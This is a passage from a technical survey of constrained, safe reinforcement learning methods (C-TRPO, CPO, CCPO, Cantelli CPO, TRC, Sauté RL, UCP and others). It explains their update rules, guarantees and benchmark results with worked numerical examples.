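The new term compares the slack of two policies, meaning the limit minus the expected cost. To construct it, Milosevic and colleagues take a convex function φ of the slack whose slope becomes infinite as the slack reaches zero. D_φ is the gap between φ and its tangent line, a construction known as a Bregman divergence. For their experiments they chose φ(x) = x log x. If the current policy has slack m and the candidate has slack m′, this gives

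D_φ = m log(m/m′) − m + m′

Suppose the limit is 25 and the current policy has an expected cost of 15, so m = 10. D_φ is 1.9 for a candidate policy with an expected cost of 20, 14 for one at 24, and 36 for one at 24.9. At 25 it is infinite, so no update from a feasible policy can reach the limit.

An algorithm cannot compute this distance, because m′ depends on the candidate's true cost. C-TRPO predicts m′ with the same kind of surrogate as CPO. It also swaps the two policies in the formula:

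D̄_φ = m′ log(m′/m) − m′ + m

The swap weakens the barrier. The term is now 6.7 at a predicted cost of 24 and 10 at the limit of 25, although its slope still becomes infinite there. C-TRPO excludes candidates with a predicted cost above 25 by setting their distance to infinity. With φ(x) = −log x, the swapped term would also be infinite at the limit, but Milosevic and colleagues got better results with φ(x) = x log x.

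When the barrier uses x log x, its strength also depends on the unit of cost. With β = 1 and a trust region of size 0.01, a policy that costs 15 per episode could raise its predicted cost by at most 0.45 in one update. If the designer measures the same cost per step, in episodes of 1,000 steps, the policy costs 0.015 and the limit is 0.025. The same settings would let the predicted cost rise almost to the limit in one update. The recommended β = 1 may therefore not suit a task that measures cost differently.

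### The update compared with CPO's

For small steps, the slack term adds (β/m)·bbᵀ to the matrix H that describes the KL divergence, where b is the cost gradient. This narrows the trust region in the direction that changes cost, and more so as the slack m shrinks. The change adds no computation, because C-TRPO handles only this one quadratic constraint, while CPO handles a quadratic constraint and a linear one.

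The table applies both updates to the two-parameter example used earlier for CPO, with a reward gradient of (1, 1), a cost gradient of (0, 1), a trust region of radius 0.2 and β = 1:

| Slack | CPO's step | Slack used | C-TRPO's step | Slack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | (0.141, 0.141) | 94% | (0.188, 0.025) | 16% |
| 0.05 | (0.194, 0.05) | 100% | (0.195, 0.009) | 19% |
| 0.01 | (0.2, 0.01) | 100% | (0.199, 0.002) | 20% |

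C-TRPO uses at most a fifth of the remaining slack in each update here, so its cost approaches the limit gradually. If the slack is 0.05 and the surrogate underestimates the new cost by 0.01, CPO exceeds the limit, while C-TRPO still has 0.03 of slack left. However, C-TRPO's predicted gain in reward is smaller, 0.205 instead of 0.244. As β shrinks to zero, its update approaches CPO's.

The narrower trust region also slows reductions in cost. With a reward gradient of (1, −1), where reward rises as cost falls, CPO would lower the cost by 0.141, but C-TRPO with a slack of 0.05 would lower it by only 0.009. This probably explains why a policy that starts over the limit can get stuck at the boundary, as Milosevic and colleagues observed. Like CPO, C-TRPO first brings such a policy back under the limit with recovery steps that ignore reward. If recovery stopped as soon as the policy was feasible,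 the policy would have almost no slack and could hardly raise or lower its cost. C-TRPO therefore continues recovery until the cost is below a lower threshold (80% of the limit in the experiments), a rule that Milosevic and colleagues call hysteresis.

### Which part of the guarantee is exact

Milosevic and colleagues prove that training that starts within the cost limit stays within it and converges to the best reward possible under that limit. The proof applies only to infinitely small steps with exact gradients, so that training follows a continuous path. It also assumes a finite number of states and actions and a policy that can represent any choice of action probabilities.

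In the delivery robot's task, with its 4% crash limit, this path would raise the share of runs on the short route towards one third without exceeding it. A penalty on the logarithm of the slack would also keep the path feasible, but it would move the endpoint. For example, adding 0.1 × log(slack) to the robot's reward would make the robot settle at a crash rate of about 3.8%. C-TRPO changes only the distance between policies, so the best feasible policy stays the same.

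For steps of ordinary size, the guarantee resembles CPO's. In terms of discounted totals, the new policy's expected cost is at most its surrogate cost plus

√(2δ′)·γε/(1−γ)², with δ′ = δ − β·D̄_φ

Here δ′ is the part of the trust region's budget left for KL divergence. The error term is never larger than CPO's, but C-TRPO favours steps that barely change the cost, and these leave δ′ almost equal to δ. In the example with a slack of 0.05, the slack term takes up 4% of the budget and reduces the error bound by 2%. This would lower CPO's worst-case excess from 140 to 137 for γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. Like CPO's bound, this one assumes exact averages. If C-TRPO breaks the limit less often in practice, it is probably because its policies stay further from the limit.

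### What the experiments measured

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 10 million steps and five seeds for each. They measured cost regret, which adds up the excess over the limit across all updates and counts a feasible policy as zero. A safe stretch of training therefore cannot offset an unsafe one. The table gives the cost regret of C-TRPO, CPO and two earlier designs:

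| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | PCPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 244 | 1,324 | 251 | 2,258 |
| HalfCheetah, speed | 105 | 1,142 | 81 | 3,473 |
| Hopper, speed | 1,056 | 3,568 | 1,423 | 3,648 |
| Humanoid, speed | 186 | 117 | 56 | 873 |
| Racecar Circle | 1,466 | 2,247 | 4,060 | 6,032 |
| Point Goal | 2,460 | 2,532 | 2,674 | 5,918 |
| Point Push | 2,626 | 2,701 | 1,825 | 2,684 |
| Car Button | 6,300 | 6,067 | 7,334 | 11,359 |

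C-TRPO reduced CPO's cost regret by 70% to 91% on three of the four speed tasks, with almost the same returns (3,099 against 3,107 on Ant, for example). On Point Goal, Point Push and Car Button it made almost no difference. Its final policies exceeded the limit of 25 on these three tasks, with average costs of 29.6, 27.1 and 36.8.

Part of the improvement comes from hysteresis, which also lowered cost regret when Milosevic and colleagues added it to CPO. But C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the new distance also helps. Returns began to fall once β exceeded 1, partly because the slack term is noisier than the KL divergence.

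Belouadah and colleagues later tested C-TRPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks as a baseline for their own method. C-TRPO met the cost limit on all five speed tasks but on only one of the four navigation tasks. It earned less reward than CPO on all four navigation tasks and had a higher cost on three of them.

Noisy estimates of slack may explain the difference between the two kinds of task. Each update in this test used 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, which is plausible when obstacles move between episodes, the estimated slack has a standard error of about 9. A policy with a true slack of 2 could easily appear to have a slack of 11, and the barrier would then be less than a fifth as strong as it should be. Milosevic and colleagues similarly found that cost regret on the Ant task rose as they added noise to the cost estimates.

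### Two designs from 2020

PCPO, the projection method described earlier, often has low cost regret in the table, but its returns are much lower than C-TRPO's. It scores 1,710 on Ant, 1,228 on HalfCheetah against C-TRPO's 2,834, and 6.9 on Racecar Circle against 30.3. This may be because the projection leaves only a short step when the policy is at its limit and most of the reward gradient points in the forbidden direction. For example, suppose the gradient is (0.1, 1) and the second coordinate is the forbidden direction. PCPO first steps by (0.02, 0.199), and the projection then removes the second coordinate, leaving (0.02, 0). CPO chooses the best step that meets both constraints, (0.2, 0), which moves ten times as far along the limit.

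First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), by Zhang, Vuong and Ross, avoids the matrix calculations of CPO. It first works out ideal action probabilities for each state, ignoring whether the network can represent them. Each new probability is proportional to π_k(a|s) × exp((A − νA_C)/τ), where ν is a multiplier on cost and τ controls how far the policy may move. If a state has two equally likely actions, A − νA_C is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and τ = 2, the first action's probability rises to 73%. Ordinary gradient steps then train the network to match these probabilities. However, ν changes gradually, as in a Lagrangian method, so it can lag behind a sudden rise in cost. FOCOPS has the highest cost regret of the four methods on seven of the eight tasks. Its final policy can still perform well. In the later test by Belouadah and colleagues, it earned 2,871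 on HalfCheetah, more than C-TRPO, at a cost of 20.3.

### Faster recovery with CSPO

In June 2026, Belouadah and colleagues returned to the Lagrangian approach with Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO). When the policy is over its limit, CSPO adds a correction to the multiplier:

λ + α × excess / ‖b‖²

Here ‖b‖ is the length of the cost gradient and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With an excess of 10 and α = 0.5, the correction is 0.2 if the gradient has length 5 and 0.05 if it has length 10. Both corrections have the same effect on the predicted cost, because a steeper cost needs a smaller correction. The correction works like the proportional term in a PID multiplier, except that its gain adapts to the gradient. It is zero once the policy is feasible, so it doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem.

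CSPO can speed up recovery, but its correction does not prevent the first violation. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the excess cost only when the excess is above a threshold. This threshold grows with the reward and cost gradients and shrinks as α rises. Below it, pursuing reward may still increase the cost.

CSPO's average cost at the end of training was below 25 on all nine tasks, and on all four navigation tasks it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. On HalfCheetah its return was 2,008, far less than those of FOCOPS and C-TRPO, which also met the limit. The comparison may have favoured CSPO, because Belouadah and colleagues set its α to 0.85 for speed tasks and 0.3 for navigation, but kept each competing method's settings the same on every task.

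Belouadah and colleagues also measured how many rounds of 20,000 steps a policy needed to get back below the limit. On Humanoid, recovery took 2.3 rounds where the cost gradient was shallow and 6.2 where it was steep, and Ant and HalfCheetah showed the same pattern. According to the formula, the correction should remove excess cost equally fast in both cases. They interpret the slower recovery as useful caution, since return hardly fell. Noise, clipping and smoothing of the gradient's length could also contribute.

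### Replacing expected cost with a measure of risk

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, changed the quantity that training controls. Their method, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), learns a risk function F for each state:

F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x)) × E[F(next state)]

s(x) runs from 0 for a safe state towards 1 for a severe violation. If every violation counted as 1, F would be the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a policy certain to first violate a constraint after 10 steps would have a risk of 0.90, one certain to do so after 100 steps would have a risk of 0.37, and one that never does would have a risk of 0. Later violations add little once a severe one has occurred, so F mainly measures whether and how soon a run fails.

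CCPO then looks for an update that improves both reward and risk. If the two gradients conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other, weights the remainders to have equal length, and adds them. In the two-parameter example, with a reward gradient of (1, 1) and a risk-reducing direction of (0, −1), the remainders are (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). The combined direction is (0.71, −0.29), which raises reward and lowers risk. CPO and C-TRPO would both let the cost rise here if it were still below the limit.

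Hao and colleagues prove that every such update improves both quantities if the gradients are exact, the objectives are smooth and the step is small enough. Under a further condition that links the risk gradient to the remaining risk, training reaches nearly the lowest possible risk in a finite number of updates and stays there. The theory also assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. It does not guarantee safety before training reaches the low-risk region.

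CCPO has no limit that the designer can set. If we apply its rule to the delivery robot, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the robot can earn more reward only by taking the short route more often. CCPO then follows only the direction that reduces risk, so the robot would end up always taking the long route, even if the designer would accept a 4% crash rate.

In a braking test from 15 starting states, CCPO stopped the car in time every time and its average cost of driving was 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also always stopped in time, but was 39% above the optimum. On four navigation tasks, Hao and colleagues measured the share of episodes with a constraint violation:

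| Task | CCPO: violations | CCPO: return | CPO: violations | CPO: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 4.9% | 23.7 | 50.2% | 22.4 |
| Car Goal | 0.5% | 28.6 | 46.9% | 12.7 |
| Doggo Goal | 0.3% | 25.1 | 4.8% | 25.7 |
| Racecar Goal | 4.5% | 13.9 | 26.1% | 17.7 |

CCPO had far fewer violations than CPO on every task, usually with little loss of return. But CPO limits average cost, not the share of episodes with a violation, so the comparison shows the benefit of training on a measure of failure more than a fault in CPO's update.

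### Guidance from nearby actions

In methods that reuse stored data from older policies, a falling multiplier can let reward push the policy back over the limit soon after it recovers. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) address this with Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint (SGPC), which checks the predicted future cost of the policy's action in each sampled state. If this cost is above the limit, the algorithm samples random changes to the action and picks the one with the lowest sum of remaining excess cost and a penalty on the size of the change.

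For example, suppose the limit is 25, the current action has a predicted cost of 30, and the penalty weight is 10. A change of 0.1 that lowers the prediction to 27 scores 3, while a change of 0.5 that lowers it to 24 scores 5. The algorithm picks the smaller change and trains the policy towards it, although the new action's predicted cost is still over the limit. The agent does not carry out the sampled action, so SGPC does not block dangerous actions during training.

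Liu and colleagues prove that every policy that satisfies the new problem's constraints also satisfies the original limit. A policy that satisfies the original limit may still violate the added constraint, because that constraint applies to individual actions. For example, a policy can have an average cost of 25 but a predicted cost of 40 from a difficult starting state. If a nearby action would reduce that cost enough, the added constraint rules the policy out, even if it is the best policy within the original limit. Their proof that the optimum stays the same covers only cases where the original optimum already satisfies the added constraint.

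The method also depends on the network that predicts cost. To correct a general bias, the algorithm subtracts the difference between the average prediction and the average measured cost. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these averages cover different states and lengths of time, so the correction is only rough. In Safety-Gymnasium tests, adding SGPC to two Lagrangian methods substantially reduced violations and swings in cost, with similar or better returns.

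### The price of zero violation

Some of the difficulty is statistical and would remain with a perfect optimizer. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) calculated how much data an algorithm needs to find a good policy when there are few enough states to list. They compared relaxed feasibility, which allows the final policy to exceed its cost limit by a small amount ε, with strict feasibility, which allows no excess. Both require a reward within ε of the best feasible policy's.

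The answer depends on the Slater constant ζ, the largest slack that any policy can achieve:

ζ = d − (lowest possible J_C)

If the limit is 25 and the safest policy costs 5, then ζ = 20. Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, removed this assumption and studied an agent that learns by acting in episodes of H steps. With S states and A actions, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

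| Setting | Small excess allowed | No excess allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discounted totals | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) samples | SA / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples |
| Learning by acting | SAH³ / ε² episodes | SAH⁵ / (ζ²ε²) episodes |

If the policy may exceed the cost limit slightly, the bounds on the number of samples are the same as for reinforcement learning without a cost limit. Allowing no excess multiplies the number of samples by a factor that depends on ζ, the gap between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy. With a simulator, the factor is 1/((1−γ)ζ)², where γ is the discount factor. For an agent that learns by acting, it is (H/ζ)², where H is the number of steps in an episode. If the safest policy has zero expected cost, the first factor is 1,600 for γ = 0.99 and a discounted limit of 2.5, and the second is also 1,600 for episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25.

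The algorithm needs the extra data because it has to aim for a cost slightly below the limit to be confident that the final policy is feasible. This safety margin must cover the error in the cost estimates, but it also reduces reward. In the delivery robot's task, lowering the crash limit by one percentage point reduces reward by 0.44. A designer who will give up at most 0.1 of reward can lower the 4% limit by only 0.225 points, and has to estimate the crash rate at least that precisely. Reducing the standard error to 0.225 points takes about 7,600 runs, while a standard error of one percentage point takes about 380. When ζ is small, even a small margin can greatly reduce reward, so the estimates have to be even more precise.

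Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid needing these extra samples in the worst case. They construct a set of tasks that differ in a single transition probability, where a tiny error in estimated cost can make the best policy look infeasible. Any algorithm that reliably meets the strict requirement needs about as many samples as their bound to tell these tasks apart. The strict bound in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) has the same extra factor, and the one in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also grows with 1/ζ².

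Strict feasibility here means that the policy the algorithm returns is within the limit with high probability. Policies used during training may exceed the limit, whereas C-TRPO aims to keep all of them within it. With a simulator, the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues returns a mixture that picks one of many policies at random for each run, and some of those policies may exceed the limit individually. The sample bounds for strict feasibility also grow to infinity as ζ approaches zero. If the limit is zero and costs are never negative, no policy has any slack, so these bounds are infinite.

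## Cantelli CPO and other limits on bad runs

An algorithm can keep expected cost within its limit at every update and still produce runs that cost far more. Tail constraints restrict those runs directly. The simplest one limits the probability that a run goes over d:

P(C > d) ≤ α

Here C is the total cost of a run and α is the share of runs that may exceed the limit d. With d = 25 and α = 5%, at most one run in twenty may have a total cost above 25. Finance uses the same rule to limit value at risk, which is the cost that at most a share α of outcomes exceed.

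CPO can already apply this rule in principle, by assigning a run a cost of 1 if its total exceeds d and 0 otherwise, but estimating the probability this way takes a lot of data. With α = 2%, a policy at the limit exceeds d in about two runs out of 100, and the whole estimate depends on those two. Tangri and Calliess replace the probability with a bound that needs only the mean and variance of C, so every run with any cost contributes to the estimate. The name Cantelli CPO comes from the title of their 2026 paper, although the text calls the method Canary.

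### From the average to a probability

Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any t > 0,

P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

Let t be d − μ, the distance from the mean to the limit. The right-hand side then bounds the probability that a run reaches d. It is at most α when (1−α)σ² ≤ α(d−μ)², and taking square roots gives

μ + √((1−α)/α) × σ ≤ d

For α = 5%, the factor in front of σ is √19, or about 4.36. With a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 4, the mean must be at least 17.4 below the limit, which is at most about 7.6. A limit on expected cost would allow a mean of up to 25.

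Tangri and Calliess write the condition without the square root, as (1/α − 1)σ² − (d − μ)² ≤ 0, and add a second condition, μ ≤ d. The two versions agree, since 1/α − 1 equals (1−α)/α. The second condition is needed because squaring d − μ removes its sign, so a policy with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4 satisfies the first condition even though nearly all its runs are over the limit.

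No rule based only on the mean and variance can safely allow a mean above 7.6. Suppose 95% of runs cost 6.65 and the other 5% cost 25. The mean is then 7.57, the standard deviation is 4, and exactly 5% of runs reach the limit. Most policies have less extreme costs and could safely have a higher mean. If costs followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the mean could be as high as 18.4.

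### How the variance enters the update

CPO's surrogate predicts quantities that add up step by step, and the variance does not. But the variance equals E[C²] − μ², and Tangri and Calliess turn E[C²] into such a sum. If a run has cost y so far, a step that costs c raises the square of the total by c² + 2yc, so the same unsafe step adds more in a run that has already cost more. Three unsafe steps at a cost of 1 each add 1, 3 and 5, which makes 9, the square of 3. The 25th unsafe step adds 49. With discounting, each term also carries discount factors.

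The agent can predict these amounts only if it knows y, so y and the current discount factor become part of the state. E[C²] is then the expected total of an ordinary cost, so CPO's surrogate applies to it. For μ², Tangri and Calliess square the surrogate for the mean. The update maximizes the surrogate reward subject to the surrogate versions of both conditions and a limit of δ on the KL divergence. As in CPO, the implementation replaces the constraints with linear and quadratic approximations and checks the step with a line search.

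The gradient of the first condition is (1/α − 1)∇σ² + 2(d − μ)∇μ, which is 19∇σ² + 34.9∇μ in the example. A policy at the boundary can therefore raise its mean cost if it makes its costs vary less from run to run. In the example, raising the mean by 1 requires lowering the variance by about 1.8, from 16 to 14.2.

When no step in the trust region satisfies both conditions, the algorithm takes a recovery step. If this step cannot bring the mean under d, it lowers the mean as far as possible. Otherwise, it keeps the mean under d and reduces the violation of the Cantelli condition.

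### What the theorem covers

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case analysis to the new update. The mean cost can exceed d by no more than it can under CPO, and a similar expression bounds how far the update can violate the Cantelli condition. Neither result guarantees that P(C > d) stays below α, and they state that no update guarantees this.

The new bound is even looser than CPO's. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, a largest cost advantage of 0.1, and the example's mean of 7.6, limit of 25 and α of 5%, the bound on the left-hand side of the Cantelli condition is about 105,000, even without the term for the second moment. If each step costs at most 1, that left-hand side cannot exceed 47,500. Tangri and Calliess did not discount costs in their experiments, and with a discount factor of 1 the bound is infinite, so the evidence for the method has to come from the measured results.

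### What the experiments found

The tests used three simulated tasks with α = 2% and 30 seeds each. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a version of the Safety Gym navigation task, and IcyLake is a 4 × 4 grid with icy tiles to avoid. CPO received the cost of 1 for each run over the limit. CVaR-CPO, another trust-region method, limits the average of the worst runs. The table covers the second half of training:

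| Task | Method | Runs over the limit | Seeds at or below 2% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Cantelli CPO | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Cantelli CPO | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Cantelli CPO | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
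| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Cantelli CPO had the fewest runs over the limit on every task, but it gave up a lot of reward. Unconstrained PPO earned 1,321 on EcoAnt and 69 on PointGoal, and Cantelli CPO earned about 6% as much on each. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO kept just as many seeds within 2% and earned more.

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, runs went over the limit less than 2% of the time on average, even though no seed ended up meeting the Cantelli condition. For α = 2%, the condition requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The median distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. The policies were still safe because actual costs were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows for. In a separate test on IcyLake, violation rates settled at between a quarter and half of α. A designer could recover some reward by setting a larger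 α, but would have to measure how much larger it can safely be on each task.

The method's advantage in data also depends on how many runs have a nonzero cost. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative error of the estimates depends on the number of informative runs. In a batch of 1,000 runs with α = 2%, about 20 runs inform an estimate of the worst 2%, while every run with a nonzero cost informs the mean and variance. This advantage disappears when most runs have zero cost. For the policy with a cost of 2,500 in 1% of runs and 0 otherwise, a batch without a costly run gives an estimated mean and variance of zero, so the policy passes the constraint check.

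### Limiting the average of the worst runs

A limit on the probability of going over d does not account for how far over a run goes. That same policy meets such a limit at α = 5%, because only 1% of its runs exceed 25. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share α of runs, reflects the size of the excess. Here it is (1% × 2,500)/5% = 500, far above the cost limit of 25.

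If a policy meets the Cantelli condition, its CVaR is also at most d, and if its CVaR is at most d, no more than a share α of its runs exceed d. Neither implication works in reverse. The table applies the rules to four policies, with d = 25 and α = 5%. The Cantelli value is μ + 4.36σ, and a policy passes if this value is at most 25:

| Policy | Average | Runs over 25 | CVaR | Cantelli value | Costliest run |
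|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 5 in 99% of runs, 30 in 1% | 5.25 | 1% | 10 | 16.1 | 30 |
| Costs 10 or 20, with equal chance | 15 | none | 20 | 36.8 | 20 |
| Costs 6 in 97% of runs, 60 in 3% | 7.6 | 3% | 38.4 | 47.8 | 60 |
| Costs 20 in 90% of runs, 60 in 10% | 24 | 10% | 60 | 76.3 | 60 |

The second policy fails the Cantelli condition even though its cost never exceeds 20. The first policy satisfies the condition, although some of its runs exceed the limit.

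Kim and Oh (2022) put a CVaR limit into a trust-region update in *TRC*. Estimating CVaR from samples takes a lot of computation, so they assume that the discounted cost of a run follows a normal distribution, which makes CVaR equal to μ plus a fixed multiple of σ. For α = 5% the multiple is 2.06, less than half of Cantelli's 4.36, so with a standard deviation of 4 the mean may be as high as 16.7.

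TRC trains a network to estimate the expected square of the cost and uses it to build a surrogate that predicts σ for a candidate policy. Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on CVaR that includes an error term for the distance between the current and candidate policies. As in CPO, the implemented update drops this term and limits the KL divergence instead. When no step meets the CVaR limit, the update only reduces CVaR.

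This method assumes that costs are normally distributed, so its estimates can be too high or too low. For the policy that costs 2,500 in 1% of runs, the formula gives a CVaR of about 435 at TRC's setting of α = 12.5%, while the true value is 200. At α = 1%, it gives about 690, while the true value is 2,500. Tangri and Calliess found that a normal distribution also underestimated the risk in their own results. With the measured mean and variance, it would have put the share of runs over the limit on the order of one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. The real share was about two million times higher on EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher on PointGoal.

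Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym's Goal task with an allowed CVaR of 0.025 unsafe steps per step:

| Robot | TRC: unsafe steps | TRC: CVaR | CPO: unsafe steps | CPO: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Car | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Doggo | 0.4% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 5.6% |

TRC met its limit on all three robots, but Kim and Oh calculated these CVaR figures with the same formula, which assumes a normal distribution, so the table does not test that assumption. They also report that TRC performed 1.93 times as well as the next best method, averaged over these tasks and another with a wheeled robot. On the Safety Gym tasks, their score divides reward by one plus the number of unsafe steps, which favours a cautious method.

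A trial on the real wheeled robot, a Jackal, is more direct evidence. After training in simulation, TRC drove it to its goal in ten runs without hitting an obstacle, while CPO hit an obstacle in four of its ten runs and earned a quarter of TRC's reward. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), a Lagrangian method with a CVaR limit, also had no collisions, but its reward was slightly negative. Ten runs are few, though, and even a robot that crashes 26% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing them all without a crash.

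### A budget for every run

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) requires every run to stay within the limit, with probability 1. Each run starts with a budget of d, and the agent's state includes the remaining budget z. After a step with cost c, z becomes (z − c)/γ, or z − c without discounting. When z falls below zero, the algorithm replaces the normal reward with a large fixed penalty at every further step.

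Suppose a robot has a cost budget of 25 and reaches a shortcut that may cost up to 10. If it has spent 5 so far, it can take the shortcut, but if it has spent 20, it has to go around. An ordinary policy receives the same position as input in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Wachi and colleagues state that when costs are never negative, a run's total cost stays within the budget d exactly when the cost of each step is no more than the budget that remains.

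In theory the penalty is infinite, and if some policy achieves a finite result under it, the best policy keeps every run within budget. The implementation uses a finite penalty, so the agent may still benefit from going over budget. Larger penalties do not always help. In a double-pendulum task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues suspect numerical problems, since the task's normal costs lie between 0 and 1.

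The evaluation used five seeds with 100 runs each. On a pendulum task, three learning algorithms stayed within budget in every run with this method, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded it in some runs. The paper describes these policies as safe with probability 1, but 500 runs within budget cannot establish that. A policy that exceeds the budget in 0.6% of runs would still have a 5% chance of staying within it in all 500.

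In the double pendulum task, the average cost can mislead even though the motion is deterministic, because the starting position varies. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average by incurring high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others. Sauté RL has to stay within the budget from every starting position. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the agent, it left much of the budget unused and did worse on the task.

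In Safety Gym, a few runs still went over budget. Most runs earned as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian's, but in a few the agent put safety first and earned much less, which lowered the average. A CVaR limit with α = 1% also left a significant number of runs over budget. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that requiring every run to stay within budget can be too restrictive, that the larger state may require more data than a Lagrangian method, and that their method does not prevent violations during training.

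### Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, also show the agent its running cost, but bring back an adaptive multiplier. Instead of limiting E[C], they limit the average excess over a budget b:

E[ max(0, C − b) ] ≤ 0

Runs below the budget contribute nothing, so low-cost runs cannot offset high-cost ones. Taken literally, the condition forbids every run over budget. The algorithm, UCP, instead allows a small positive tolerance, so that the multiplier can fall again once the policy is within it. The tolerance still limits only an average, so an average excess of 0.6 could come from 10% of runs going over budget by 6 or from 0.024% going over by 2,500.

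UCP also trains a network to predict the whole distribution of future cost, since the mean alone does not determine the average excess. Each training run starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, and the multiplier depends on that budget. A designer can then change the budget without retraining the agent, as with Sauté RL.

The clearest test compares versions of the algorithm on one navigation task, Car Goal 1, with a budget of 25:

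| Version | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP trained for one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Limit on expected cost, random budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Limit on expected cost, one budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Limit on expected cost, running cost hidden | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

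All five versions have an average cost below 25, so all are feasible in the usual sense. With random budgets, changing only the constraint reduced the share of runs over budget from 36.4% to 9.4% and the average excess from about 7.6 to 0.6, while return fell by 2%. When training used a single budget, return fell by 18%, but fewer than 1% of runs went over budget.

On the wider benchmark, UCP beat every baseline on 16 navigation tasks and matched or beat them on six speed tasks. The new constraint explains only part of this lead. On Car Goal 1, the best earlier scores within the limit were 29.1 for a method that learns a model of the environment and 22.1 for one that does not. The last version in the table, which has an ordinary limit on expected cost, scored 36.7, so most of the improvement on this task came from the underlying learning algorithm. After training, Moghimi and Ávila Pires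 also chose the best of four budgets for each task, considering only those that kept the average cost below 25.

A version with separate budgets can treat different harms differently. On Car Goal 2, with budgets of 15 each for hazards, contact with vases and moving vases, it got a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, while the single-budget version got 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. The paper gives no guarantee that the algorithm is optimal or safe, and lists this as its main limitation.

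### When no policy can rule out failure

The strictest rule, that no run may fail, can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a drone flies for 1,000 steps, and at each step a gust of wind has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of throwing it against a wall, whatever the drone does. Even under the best policy, about 1% of flights then end in a crash, so the drone can meet a limit of 2% on the probability of a crash but not a limit of zero.

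*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) states exactly when a policy can avoid ever failing. It starts with a list of the unsafe states and works backwards, adding every state in which every action can lead to a state already on the list. A policy that never fails must stay out of every state on the completed list, so it exists only if runs start outside the list. The probability of a bad outcome doesn't matter, only whether it is possible. In the drone's case every state is on the list, so no pilot, careful or reckless, satisfies the rule.

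*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that each task has a minimal damage budget that a policy can guarantee with probability 1. This budget may be far larger than the expected damage. If a walking robot can slip on any step, a run of 1,000 steps could contain 1,000 slips. A guarantee for every run would then need a budget of 1,000 slips, even if the expected number is 0.01.

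If no policy can satisfy a rule, an algorithm also has little basis for choosing between policies. In the exact version of Sauté RL, every policy would have an infinite penalty, so the careful pilot would rank no higher than the reckless one. A finite penalty restores the ranking, but the agent then weighs failure against reward. Even when theory doesn't rule out zero violations, they can be unachievable in practice. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that standard algorithms with a limit of zero still had violations after training converged, and gives this as the reason most studies tolerate a few.

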